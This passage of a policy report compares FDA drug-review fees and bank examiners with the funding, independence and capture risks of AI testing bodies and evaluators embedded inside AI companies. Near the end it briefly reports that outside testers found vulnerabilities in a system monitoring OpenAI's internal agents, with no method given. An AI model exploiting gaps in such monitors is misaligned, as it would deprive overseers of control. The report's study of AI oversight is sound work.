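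The current law expires on 30 September 2027. Talks on the next one began in July 2025, when FDA commissioner Marty Makary said he would like lower fees to help small companies (Eglovitch 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). Technical talks with industry had ended by mid-May 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. In August, the FDA published the proposed letter, which covers 2028 to 2032, and it took public comments until 16 October. It must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress could still change the terms, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, and the FDA loses its power to collect the fees if no new law passes in time.

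The proposed letter would let the FDA extend a target date once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The extension could matter more than the size of the fee, because the most serious safety criticism of the programme is about decisions reviewers make just before a deadline.

### Faster reviews

By 2001 the average review took 19 months, 14 months less than a decade earlier. Approval times had already been falling before 1992, so the fees don't explain the whole decline. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk, Philipson and Strobeck, 2005) accounted for that trend and found that the act still cut approval times well below what would otherwise have been expected. It also found no significant difference between the shares of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees began.

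Withdrawals are a rough measure of safety because they are so rare that a few drugs can make the record look reassuring or alarming, depending on how the researcher divides the years. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, put the withdrawal rate at 3.1% for drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 and 3.5% for those approved between 1993 and 2000. For the last four of those years, however, the rate was above 5%.

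Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of speed against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that companies and patients had gained $14 billion to $31 billion from having drugs on the market sooner, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted during the act's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, they found that patients had lost no more than about 56,000 years of life to these drugs.

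On these figures, the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm. But the researchers estimated economic gains from sales and converted them into years of life at $100,000 each, rather than counting the lives each drug saved. The result therefore depends on how closely people's spending on a drug reflects what it does for their health. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that turned out to be more dangerous than expected but stayed on the market with stronger warnings. The study is good evidence that long delays were harmful, but it is less useful for deciding whether a review should take ten months or twelve.

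### Approvals just before a deadline

In *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) suspected that reviewers who were running out of time might approve drugs with questions still open. After the fees began, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadlines. They found that 14% of drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of those approved at other times. A serious safety problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

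The FDA said it could not reproduce the researchers' numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That seems inconsistent with the researchers' data, in which only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were in the group near the deadline. The two sides therefore probably classified some drugs differently, as well as disagreeing about which had safety problems.

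Carpenter corrected the data a few months later. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

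These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap is sensitive to errors in the records. If the first group had four fewer problem drugs and the second had four more, the rates would be 10% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both sides had admitted or alleged mistakes on about that scale.

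Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and carry more risk whatever the deadline. A larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked deadlines with safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and contained clear data errors. When they corrected the data and allowed for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also taken part in the 2008 dispute and Carpenter had his own published finding to defend.

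No one has proven that the deadlines harmed drug safety. But reviewers clearly decided more often just before a deadline, and the rush probably made at least some of those decisions worse.

### Money, deadlines and negotiations

The 1992 act introduced new money and deadlines together, and its renewals gave companies a regular chance to negotiate over how the FDA works. Studies that compare reviews before and after the act measure the combined effect of these changes. Berndt and colleagues' result, for example, doesn't show that fees speed up reviews more than an equal appropriation from Congress would.

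Company fees seem to have sped up drug review mainly by paying for more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews became faster as the FDA's staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for those staff. If that is right, Congress could have bought much of the improvement with an ordinary appropriation. But it had chosen not to for years, and the fees let it expand the agency without raising taxes.

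The argument over safety is mostly about the deadlines. Nearly all the drugs in Carpenter's 2008 comparison were reviewed by an agency that already had fee money, so the money can't easily explain why those approved near a deadline did worse. Congress could set the same deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes, or it could collect fees without setting any deadlines. Carpenter and his co-authors preferred something like the second option. According to Psychiatric Times, they argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk.

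The effect of industry's place in the negotiations is harder to measure, because every renewal since 1992 has involved industry and no American drug programme without it exists for comparison. *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2017) traced how the agreements changed. The first was mainly about the speed of reviews. Later ones dealt increasingly with how companies develop drugs and what evidence the FDA will accept, and included more meetings between reviewers and companies during development. In fiscal 2024, the programme had nearly 5,000 such meetings, including those the FDA replaced with written answers.

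At first the FDA could spend company fees only on reviewing applications. Congress later let it spend them on work during a drug's development and on safety monitoring after approval. For the first decade, though, the agency's fee income for reviews grew while it had to find other money to monitor drugs already on the market. Rare side effects often appear only at that stage.

*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018*, a later study by the same three researchers, found that the share of new drugs supported by at least two main trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% in 2015–2017. The fee negotiations may have contributed, but so did a shift toward drugs for cancer and rare diseases, for which large trials are difficult, and other laws that encouraged faster approval. The study can't determine how much each mattered.

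### Drug agencies that rely even more on fees

Several foreign agencies get a larger share of their income from industry than the FDA does. *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 BMJ investigation by the journalist Maryanne Demasi, put the share at 96% for Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, 89% for the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and 86% for Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). These are shares of somewhat different budgets, so small differences between them mean little.

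The EMA depends more on fees than the FDA does, but it has reviewed drugs more slowly. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared decisions from 2001 to 2010 and found that the median review took 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA. European law gives the EMA 210 days to assess a drug, not counting pauses while companies answer questions. The EMA's fees don't come from a five-year bargain like the American one, and it passes much of the money to national regulators, whose experts do most of the assessing. An agency's organisation and deadlines seem to affect its speed more than the share of its budget that comes from fees.

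A fee-funded agency can be vulnerable when it loses paid work, as Britain's MHRA did after Brexit. The MHRA used to earn a good part of its income by assessing drugs for the EMA. When it lost that work and the income from it, it planned to cut about a fifth of its staff, although Britain still needed a drug regulator of much the same size. By 2023 the agency had serious backlogs in clinical trials and licensing.

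Australia recovers almost all of its regulator's costs through application fees and annual charges on products. The government sets those charges, and companies that want to sell in Australia can't avoid them by choosing another regulator. This protects the agency's budget, but leaves it with very little public money to fall back on if that income drops. The high share of costs recovered from companies doesn't show whether the agency is more sympathetic to industry.

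### The staff cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, and said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. But reviewers depend on other staff, and the cuts hit people who worked on policy, communications and administration. A government-wide hiring freeze had already begun in January.

The FDA kept collecting fees but struggled to hire staff with them. According to the agency, it had planned to hire 82 people in fiscal 2025 for work promised at the last renewal, but hired 24. It also filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle a growing workload. Spending on operations fell by a third, and unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

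Total staff-years on drug review still rose by 3% that year, but they fell by about 1% at the main drug centre and by 18% at the inspections office. These figures understate the change, because an employee who left in July had already worked for most of the fiscal year. The FDA expected the payroll it charged to fees to fall by 6% in 2026. If the cost of each employee rose by about 4%, as it had the year before, fee-funded staff-years would fall by roughly 10%, a loss of about 400.

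In June 2025 KalVista announced that, because of a heavy workload and limited resources, the FDA would miss its target date for deciding on the company's drug for a rare swelling disease. The agency approved the drug a few weeks later. The fees are supposed to prevent this kind of delay, though a short delay to one drug doesn't show that reviews in general got slower.

The FDA expected its unspent fees to reach about $600 million by the end of fiscal 2026. The law caps this reserve at 14 weeks of spending, so the agency expected to have to lower its fees for 2027. The application fee did fall by 1.7% and the programme fee by 5.7%, even though the base amount in the formula rose by almost 6%, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The most likely reason is the large reserve, which had built up partly because the government had not hired the staff that companies had agreed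 to pay for.

### How far the lessons apply to AI testing

In 2025 companies paid the FDA programme fees on 2,781 products, so the agency could lose almost any one customer without much difficulty. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If five companies split the $84 million cost of an equipped CAISI equally, each would pay $16.8 million, and losing one would remove a fifth of the budget. A tester would have good reason to worry about any one of them leaving the market or refusing to pay.

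Copying the five-year bargain would also give AI developers more influence over their regulator than drug companies have over theirs. Drug companies negotiate through trade associations whose members include competitors of very different sizes. A few AI companies could agree on a common position much more easily, and they would know far more than the government about how long a proper test takes.

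A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so when a review runs late, the company loses sales but the public is still protected. AISI and CAISI can't block a model's release. If they run late, the developer can release the model anyway, so the deadline puts pressure on the tester instead of the company. The voluntary American process, which allows 30 days for review before a broad release, has this weakness, and an overloaded tester would have to choose between a quick test and no test.

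Drug reviewers can also rely on well-established methods. Companies usually have to show in controlled trials that a drug works, and the FDA can tell them years in advance what kind of trial it expects. The additional reviewers the agency hired in the 1990s could use methods their colleagues already knew. AI testers are still working out what a good test is. They could easily meet a speed target by making fewer attempts to break a model's safeguards, which would make the testing less thorough.

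In fiscal 2024, the FDA's drug programme cost about $14 million for each of the 127 new applications it handled. That figure overstates the cost of judging one application because it includes industry meetings and oversight of nearly 12,000 experimental drugs. An equipped CAISI that tested 36 models a year would spend about $2.3 million on each. Even allowing for the FDA's wider duties, the largest budget proposals for AI testing look modest compared with spending on drug review.

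The funding safeguards would be easier to copy than the performance goals. But a minimum public contribution for AI testing would have to rise with the cost of the work, not just with inflation. The safeguards could protect CAISI's budget from Congress, but the center would still be part of the Commerce Department, where a hiring freeze could leave its posts empty and the White House could remove its director.

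## What does bank supervision show about examiner numbers and examiners based inside firms?

Bank supervisors watch a whole firm for as long as it is in business, while drug reviewers judge one product at a time. An AI regulator would need to work more like a bank supervisor if companies use their riskiest models internally before release. American supervisors have based staff inside the largest banks for decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that practice in September 2026 as a precedent for embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

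### How bank supervisors work

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. State agencies also examine the banks they charter, so many banks have two supervisors.

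A bank normally gets a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is healthy and has less than $3 billion in assets. Examiners read loan files, check how the bank measures its risks and question its managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each part of the CAMELS system, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give the bank an overall rating and a list of problems to fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, the agency can issue a formal order or a fine.

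The ratings are confidential, and the bank is not allowed to disclose them. Publishing a rating of 4 could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were worried about.

At the largest banks, a team of examiners works year-round, often from offices in the bank's buildings. The OCC had roughly 60 people assigned to Wells Fargo in the mid-2010s. These teams can attend meetings, see internal reports and follow a problem from month to month. A bank can complain to the agency about its examiners, but it can't remove them. The law gives examiners access to the bank's records and makes it a crime to obstruct an examination.

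### Who pays the examiners

The OCC receives no appropriation. It charges each bank a levy twice a year, based on the bank's assets, at a rate that falls as the bank gets bigger. A bank with an overall rating of 3 pays 50% more on its first $40 billion of assets, and one rated 4 or 5 pays double on that portion. The surcharge covers the extra work that a troubled bank creates. It also means the agency doesn't lose money by giving a bad rating, at least as long as the bank stays under OCC supervision.

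Before the cuts of 2025, the OCC had around 3,500 staff and spent about $1.2 billion a year, or around $340,000 per person. That is about a quarter less than the $456,000 per post, including overheads, contracts and computing, in IFP's model for an equipped CAISI.

The FDIC pays its examiners from banks' deposit insurance premiums. The Federal Reserve uses its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it owns. Neither agency charges a state-chartered bank for an examination, so such a bank pays only its state supervisor. A national bank pays the full cost of its supervision through the OCC's levy.

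None of these arrangements protected the agencies from the government in power. In spring 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, leaving around 5,000. That October Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026. Most of the Fed's examiners work for its regional banks and were not included in that figure. The OCC lost staff through the government's offer of paid resignations, merged its large-bank and small-bank groups, and, from January 2026, dropped its fixed list of examination tasks for community banks.

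The cuts didn't save any appropriated money, because industry funded the budget. That funding didn't guarantee that the posts would be staffed, just as the FDA couldn't hire some of the drug reviewers that company fees paid for.

### What do more examiners achieve?

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison of banks would therefore make examiners look like a cause of trouble. To avoid this, researchers have looked for cases in which the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

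Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case from the savings and loan industry in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983 the federal supervisor of thrifts, which take savings and make mortgages, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of the office's 48 supervisory staff made the move. Examinations in the region, which included Texas and Louisiana, fell by about a third, from 261 in the year before the move to 173 two years later.

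Thrifts in the region still faced the same rules as thrifts elsewhere, but fewer examiners were checking them. They responded by growing faster and putting more money into risky assets, particularly real estate ventures, which led to costlier failures. The oil bust would have hurt Texas thrifts anyway, but oil prices did not collapse until 1986, more than two years after the examiners left. The bust can therefore explain why the risks turned out badly more easily than why the thrifts took them.

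The office eventually hired replacements, but by then the thrifts had made the loans. For a testing body, the equivalent would be a hiring freeze or failed relocation in a year when several companies release much stronger models.

Smaller differences in supervision matter too. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest few banks in each get extra attention from supervisors. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district may be no bigger than a bank that ranks tenth in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of supervisors' hours to confirm that the top-ranked banks got more attention even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts.

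The banks that got more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which matters for AI because companies often argue that close oversight will hold them back. But all the banks in the study already had a working supervisor, so its findings apply more to adding examiners to an established agency than to creating a new one.

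Rezende and Wu also found, in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014), that banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits. They compared banks just above and just below the asset thresholds at which the law requires more frequent examinations. In Portugal, Bonfim and colleagues found in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2023) that a bank became up to 20% less likely to refinance a failing borrower after inspectors reviewed the bank's loans on site.

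All of these results come from banking, where an examiner can compare thousands of loans with a long record of which kinds go bad. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so an extra AI tester might at first achieve less than an extra bank examiner. An extra tester might instead achieve more because so few people are doing the job, and the banking studies don't show which is the case.

### Where to send scarce examiners

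Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the Federal Reserve's records of working hours to estimate how supervisors decide to divide their time among banks. In their model, an hour of supervision lowers a bank's risk, but supervisors have a limited number of hours. The researchers inferred from the recorded hours how much weight supervisors gave to trouble at banks of different sizes.

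They found large economies of scale in supervision. A bank ten times as big as another doesn't need ten times as many hours for the same reduction in risk, because much of the work, such as learning how the bank is run, has to be done once per bank, whatever its size. They also found that supervisors cared disproportionately about the biggest banks, especially after the 2008 crisis, when supervisors moved hours to them from smaller banks. That shift raised average risk across all banks.

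That was not necessarily a mistake. A giant bank's failure does far more damage than a small bank's, so supervisors may sensibly accept more small failures to prevent a large one. But someone has to make that trade-off, and a shortage of staff increases the harm it does.

An AI regulator following this approach would assign most of its staff to the three or four leading developers. Economies of scale favour this, because examiners who have learned a company's systems can apply that knowledge to its next model. The risk is that nobody would have time to visit a developer just behind the frontier with weaker safeguards. A bank's size is a fair guide to the harm its failure would cause, but a small AI company with a strong model and poor security could do as much harm as a large one.

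### Too few examiners, or examiners who didn't act?

Two large banks failed in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank on the 10th and Signature Bank on the 12th. Their supervisors each published a review the following month.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to more than $211 billion, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had found many problems but underestimated how serious some of them were.

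Supervisors were slow to act. They downgraded the bank in August 2022 and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but were still working on it seven months later, when depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Staff told the review they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

Staffing played some part. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision headcount fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to watch. But supervisors had already issued 31 findings, and ten more examiners issuing ten more findings would probably not have saved the bank. Barr blamed a change in supervisory culture under his predecessor. That conclusion suited him because he wanted tougher rules, but the number of findings and the unfinished agreement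 support it.

Staff shortages affected the supervision of Signature Bank much more directly. Since 2020, an average of 40% of large-bank examiner posts in the FDIC's New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC's review found that this affected the quality and timeliness of its examinations. Some results reached the bank late, which made them less useful. The review also concluded that the agency should have escalated its concerns sooner, so more staff alone would not have been enough here either.

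The OCC's supervision of Wells Fargo is the clearest case of a supervisor failing despite having enough people. The bank's employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, in order to meet sales targets. The OCC's own 2017 review found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the sales incentives, and had not followed them up properly. The agency had a team of roughly 60, enough to investigate, but it first fined the bank over the practice in 2016.

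A larger budget would fix Signature's problem but not Wells Fargo's, which calls for an agency to set deadlines for itself. For example, it could decide in advance that a serious finding left open for 90 days goes automatically to the head of the agency, or that a company can't release its next model until it has dealt with the finding. AISI and CAISI can set the first rule but have no power to impose the second. The European AI Office can restrict a model in serious cases, but it will face the same pressure to delay action by holding another technical dialogue.

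### What happens when banks choose their supervisor

An American bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, and its levy then goes to the new supervisor. A supervisor that relies on levies therefore has a reason to keep banks happy, even though no bank chooses its examiners or pays them directly.

Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this schedule to compare the two groups' ratings of the same banks, so that differences in ratings reflect the examiners and not the banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of those downgrades at the next visit.

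When state and federal examiners took turns, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations than after state ones. In states where the gap between state and federal ratings was wider, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the government's bailout money after 2008.

The gap was related to how much weight state examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. A state examiner may worry more about how a downgrade will affect lending in a small town. The researchers did not find that state agencies were competing for fees, and they found no support for explanations based on officials' self-interest, including later jobs in industry.

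Better evidence of competition comes from banks that switched supervisors. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that supervisors rated incoming banks more favorably than similar banks they already supervised. The banks that switched then failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that their ratings had been too generous.

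The worst case was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that relied on levies from the thrifts it supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched from a national bank charter to a thrift charter, and its very large levy payments moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

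The office's examiners found more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual in five years, by the subcommittee's count, but their superiors took no strong enforcement action until 2008. The superiors also resisted the FDIC, which wanted to send in its own examiners and lower the bank's rating. In an email, the office's director called the bank "my largest constituent". Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office in 2010, and other agencies took over its work the next year.

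The levy alone didn't cause this. The OCC has the same kind of levy, and a sympathetic director might have been just as lenient if an appropriation had funded the office. But the office would have lost an eighth of its income or more if one payer had left, which that payer could legally do. An AI regulator funded by a levy would depend even more on each payer, because so few developers would share the cost. Whether developers could leave would depend on the law. They couldn't switch if the law made them pay a levy to a single regulator, but a system of several approved auditors, like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would let them choose a lenient one.

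### Examiners who grow close to their bank

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed. Their 2009 report described staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses, waited for consensus before acting, and deferred too much to the banks they supervised.

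Some interviewees blamed the practice of basing examiners inside banks. One told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Others described colleagues who relied on the bank's goodwill to get information and avoided conflict to preserve that goodwill. Even examiners who can legally demand a document find their work easier when managers volunteer it.

The interviews show that capture can happen without a job offer or levy, and that a few weeks of shared offices and daily favours may be enough. There were only two dozen interviews, all at one institution, so they can't show how common this was.

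A later dispute at the New York Fed suggests that the problem continued after the report. Carmen Segarra joined its team at Goldman Sachs in 2011, concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and was fired after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed said it had fired her for her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, in which her colleagues sound very anxious not to offend Goldman.

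Moving examiners out has drawbacks too. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that banks whose supervisor closed its local office then paid out cash to shareholders, took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail. If the local examiners had been badly captured, their departure should have done little harm. The result suggests that nearby examiners know things that distant ones miss. It doesn't prove that resident teams are worth the risk, because these examiners worked near the banks, not inside them.

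Supervisors usually compromise by rotating examiners. The OCC, for example, limits the lead examiner at a large bank to about five years. That can't prevent the early deference described in Beim's report, which set in within three weeks. It mainly keeps examiners from spending a whole career supervising people they have befriended. There is little good direct evidence on the effects of rotating individual examiners.

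The study by Agarwal and colleagues points to a stronger form of rotation, in which a different agency does the next examination. State and federal examiners don't share the habits and boss that two examiners from one agency may have in common, and their disagreement exposed leniency that neither agency would have noticed in its own files. AISI and CAISI could alternate on the same company's models, or a government team could repeat part of a private evaluator's work. Either would need the company's consent today, and the first would also need cooperation between governments, which has not always gone smoothly.

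### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September essay, Amodei called on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic committed to this on its own and mentioned METR as a possible evaluator.

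The first formal appointment went to a consulting company, Accenture, which Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture is to attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each, more than twice the $84 million for an equipped CAISI, though the sum may cover more than evaluation.

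METR's team followed in October. Six of its employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

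Accenture doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

The industry as a whole has promised less. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that promise with an annual audit, without basing any outside examiners in its offices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message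 to the companies as "police yourselves". President Trump also plans a board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but its ten members could hardly do the work of an examination team themselves, though they could direct one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios. OpenAI has already let outsiders in for shorter projects. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A bank examiner would normally check for fixes at the next visit, but a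 visiting team can return only if the company arranges it.

### Who can remove them, and what they may publish

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident examiners at the largest banks. The closest similarity is daily access, but the comparison is weakest on everything that gives an examiner authority.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
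| Who selects them | The supervisory agency | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic, with Accenture's agreement |
| Who pays | All supervised banks through a levy, or the agency's own income | No payment from Anthropic for its assessment; free tokens | Anthropic |
| Who can end their access | The agency | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What they may publish | Formal orders; ratings and most findings stay secret | Its own assessments, with redactions | No common standard |
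| Can they order changes? | Yes, through the agency | No | No |
| Source | | Bot Mutiny; Anthropic | Stanciuc |

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

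His objection about authority is the hardest to answer. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's team, so the company could end the arrangement as soon as the team became inconvenient. Doing so would bring bad publicity, since Anthropic has promised access so publicly. That may be enough to prevent an obvious expulsion, but it is less likely to prevent smaller refusals, one of which has already happened.

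From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR, which had not yet reached a conclusion on this, disclosed the change. A national bank cannot withdraw part of its books from an examination.

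The same project shows how important the right to publish is. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether it applied to each redacted passage.

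The redaction rights that Anthropic announced in October sound narrower. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The research assessment had begun two months earlier, which may be why it was subject to broader rights. The next few reports will show whether less evidence is redacted under the new terms.

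METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A bank examiner's similar disagreement would usually stay confidential. METR's arrangement is better than the banking model in this one respect, because other researchers can see the dispute and take a side.

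Publication can also make an evaluator more cautious. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capabilities or safety. According to a comment published with the report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it withheld some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. Bot Mutiny reported that METR later acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. Beim's interviewees had described the same fear, even though they had legal authority.

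Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. One reason is that outsiders could then judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The case for secrecy is weaker for AI companies than for banks, because an AI company has no depositors who might panic overnight. Some details would help attackers or competitors and have to stay private, but a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy usually doesn't fall into that category.

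### What a public version would need

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, posted on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law. His five principles for legislation also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

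A legal requirement would remove the company's power to end the arrangement, but only if the law also says who selects the evaluators. A company that could choose its own evaluators and replace them freely would be in much the same position as Countrywide when it chose its supervisor. If a public body assigned them instead, a company that disliked its team could not switch to another. The evaluators could still work for private organisations, provided the public body decides where they go and can send them back.

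The staff would not be a large expense. Placing six people at each of five AI companies would take 30 people and, at IFP's $456,000 per post, cost about $13.7 million a year, or 16% of the budget for an equipped CAISI. METR's assessment used about half a person-year, or around $240,000 at the same rate. Teams the size of the OCC's at Wells Fargo would take 300 people and cost $137 million a year. But six good people might see most of an AI company's riskiest work, because it is concentrated in a few research teams, whereas Wells Fargo has thousands of branches and millions of loans.

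According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Job offers are a particular risk for evaluators who work inside the company they evaluate. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and arranged for a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

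Rotation would be cheap by comparison. If each evaluator stayed at one company for three years, ten of the 30 would move each year. Overlapping each with a successor for three months would take two and a half person-years and cost about $1.1 million a year. Rotation would not prevent the deference that Beim's interviewee saw after three weeks, so the body would also need a second team, based in its own offices, to read the embedded team's notes and decide when a finding has gone unanswered for too long.

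## What happens when companies pay those who test them?

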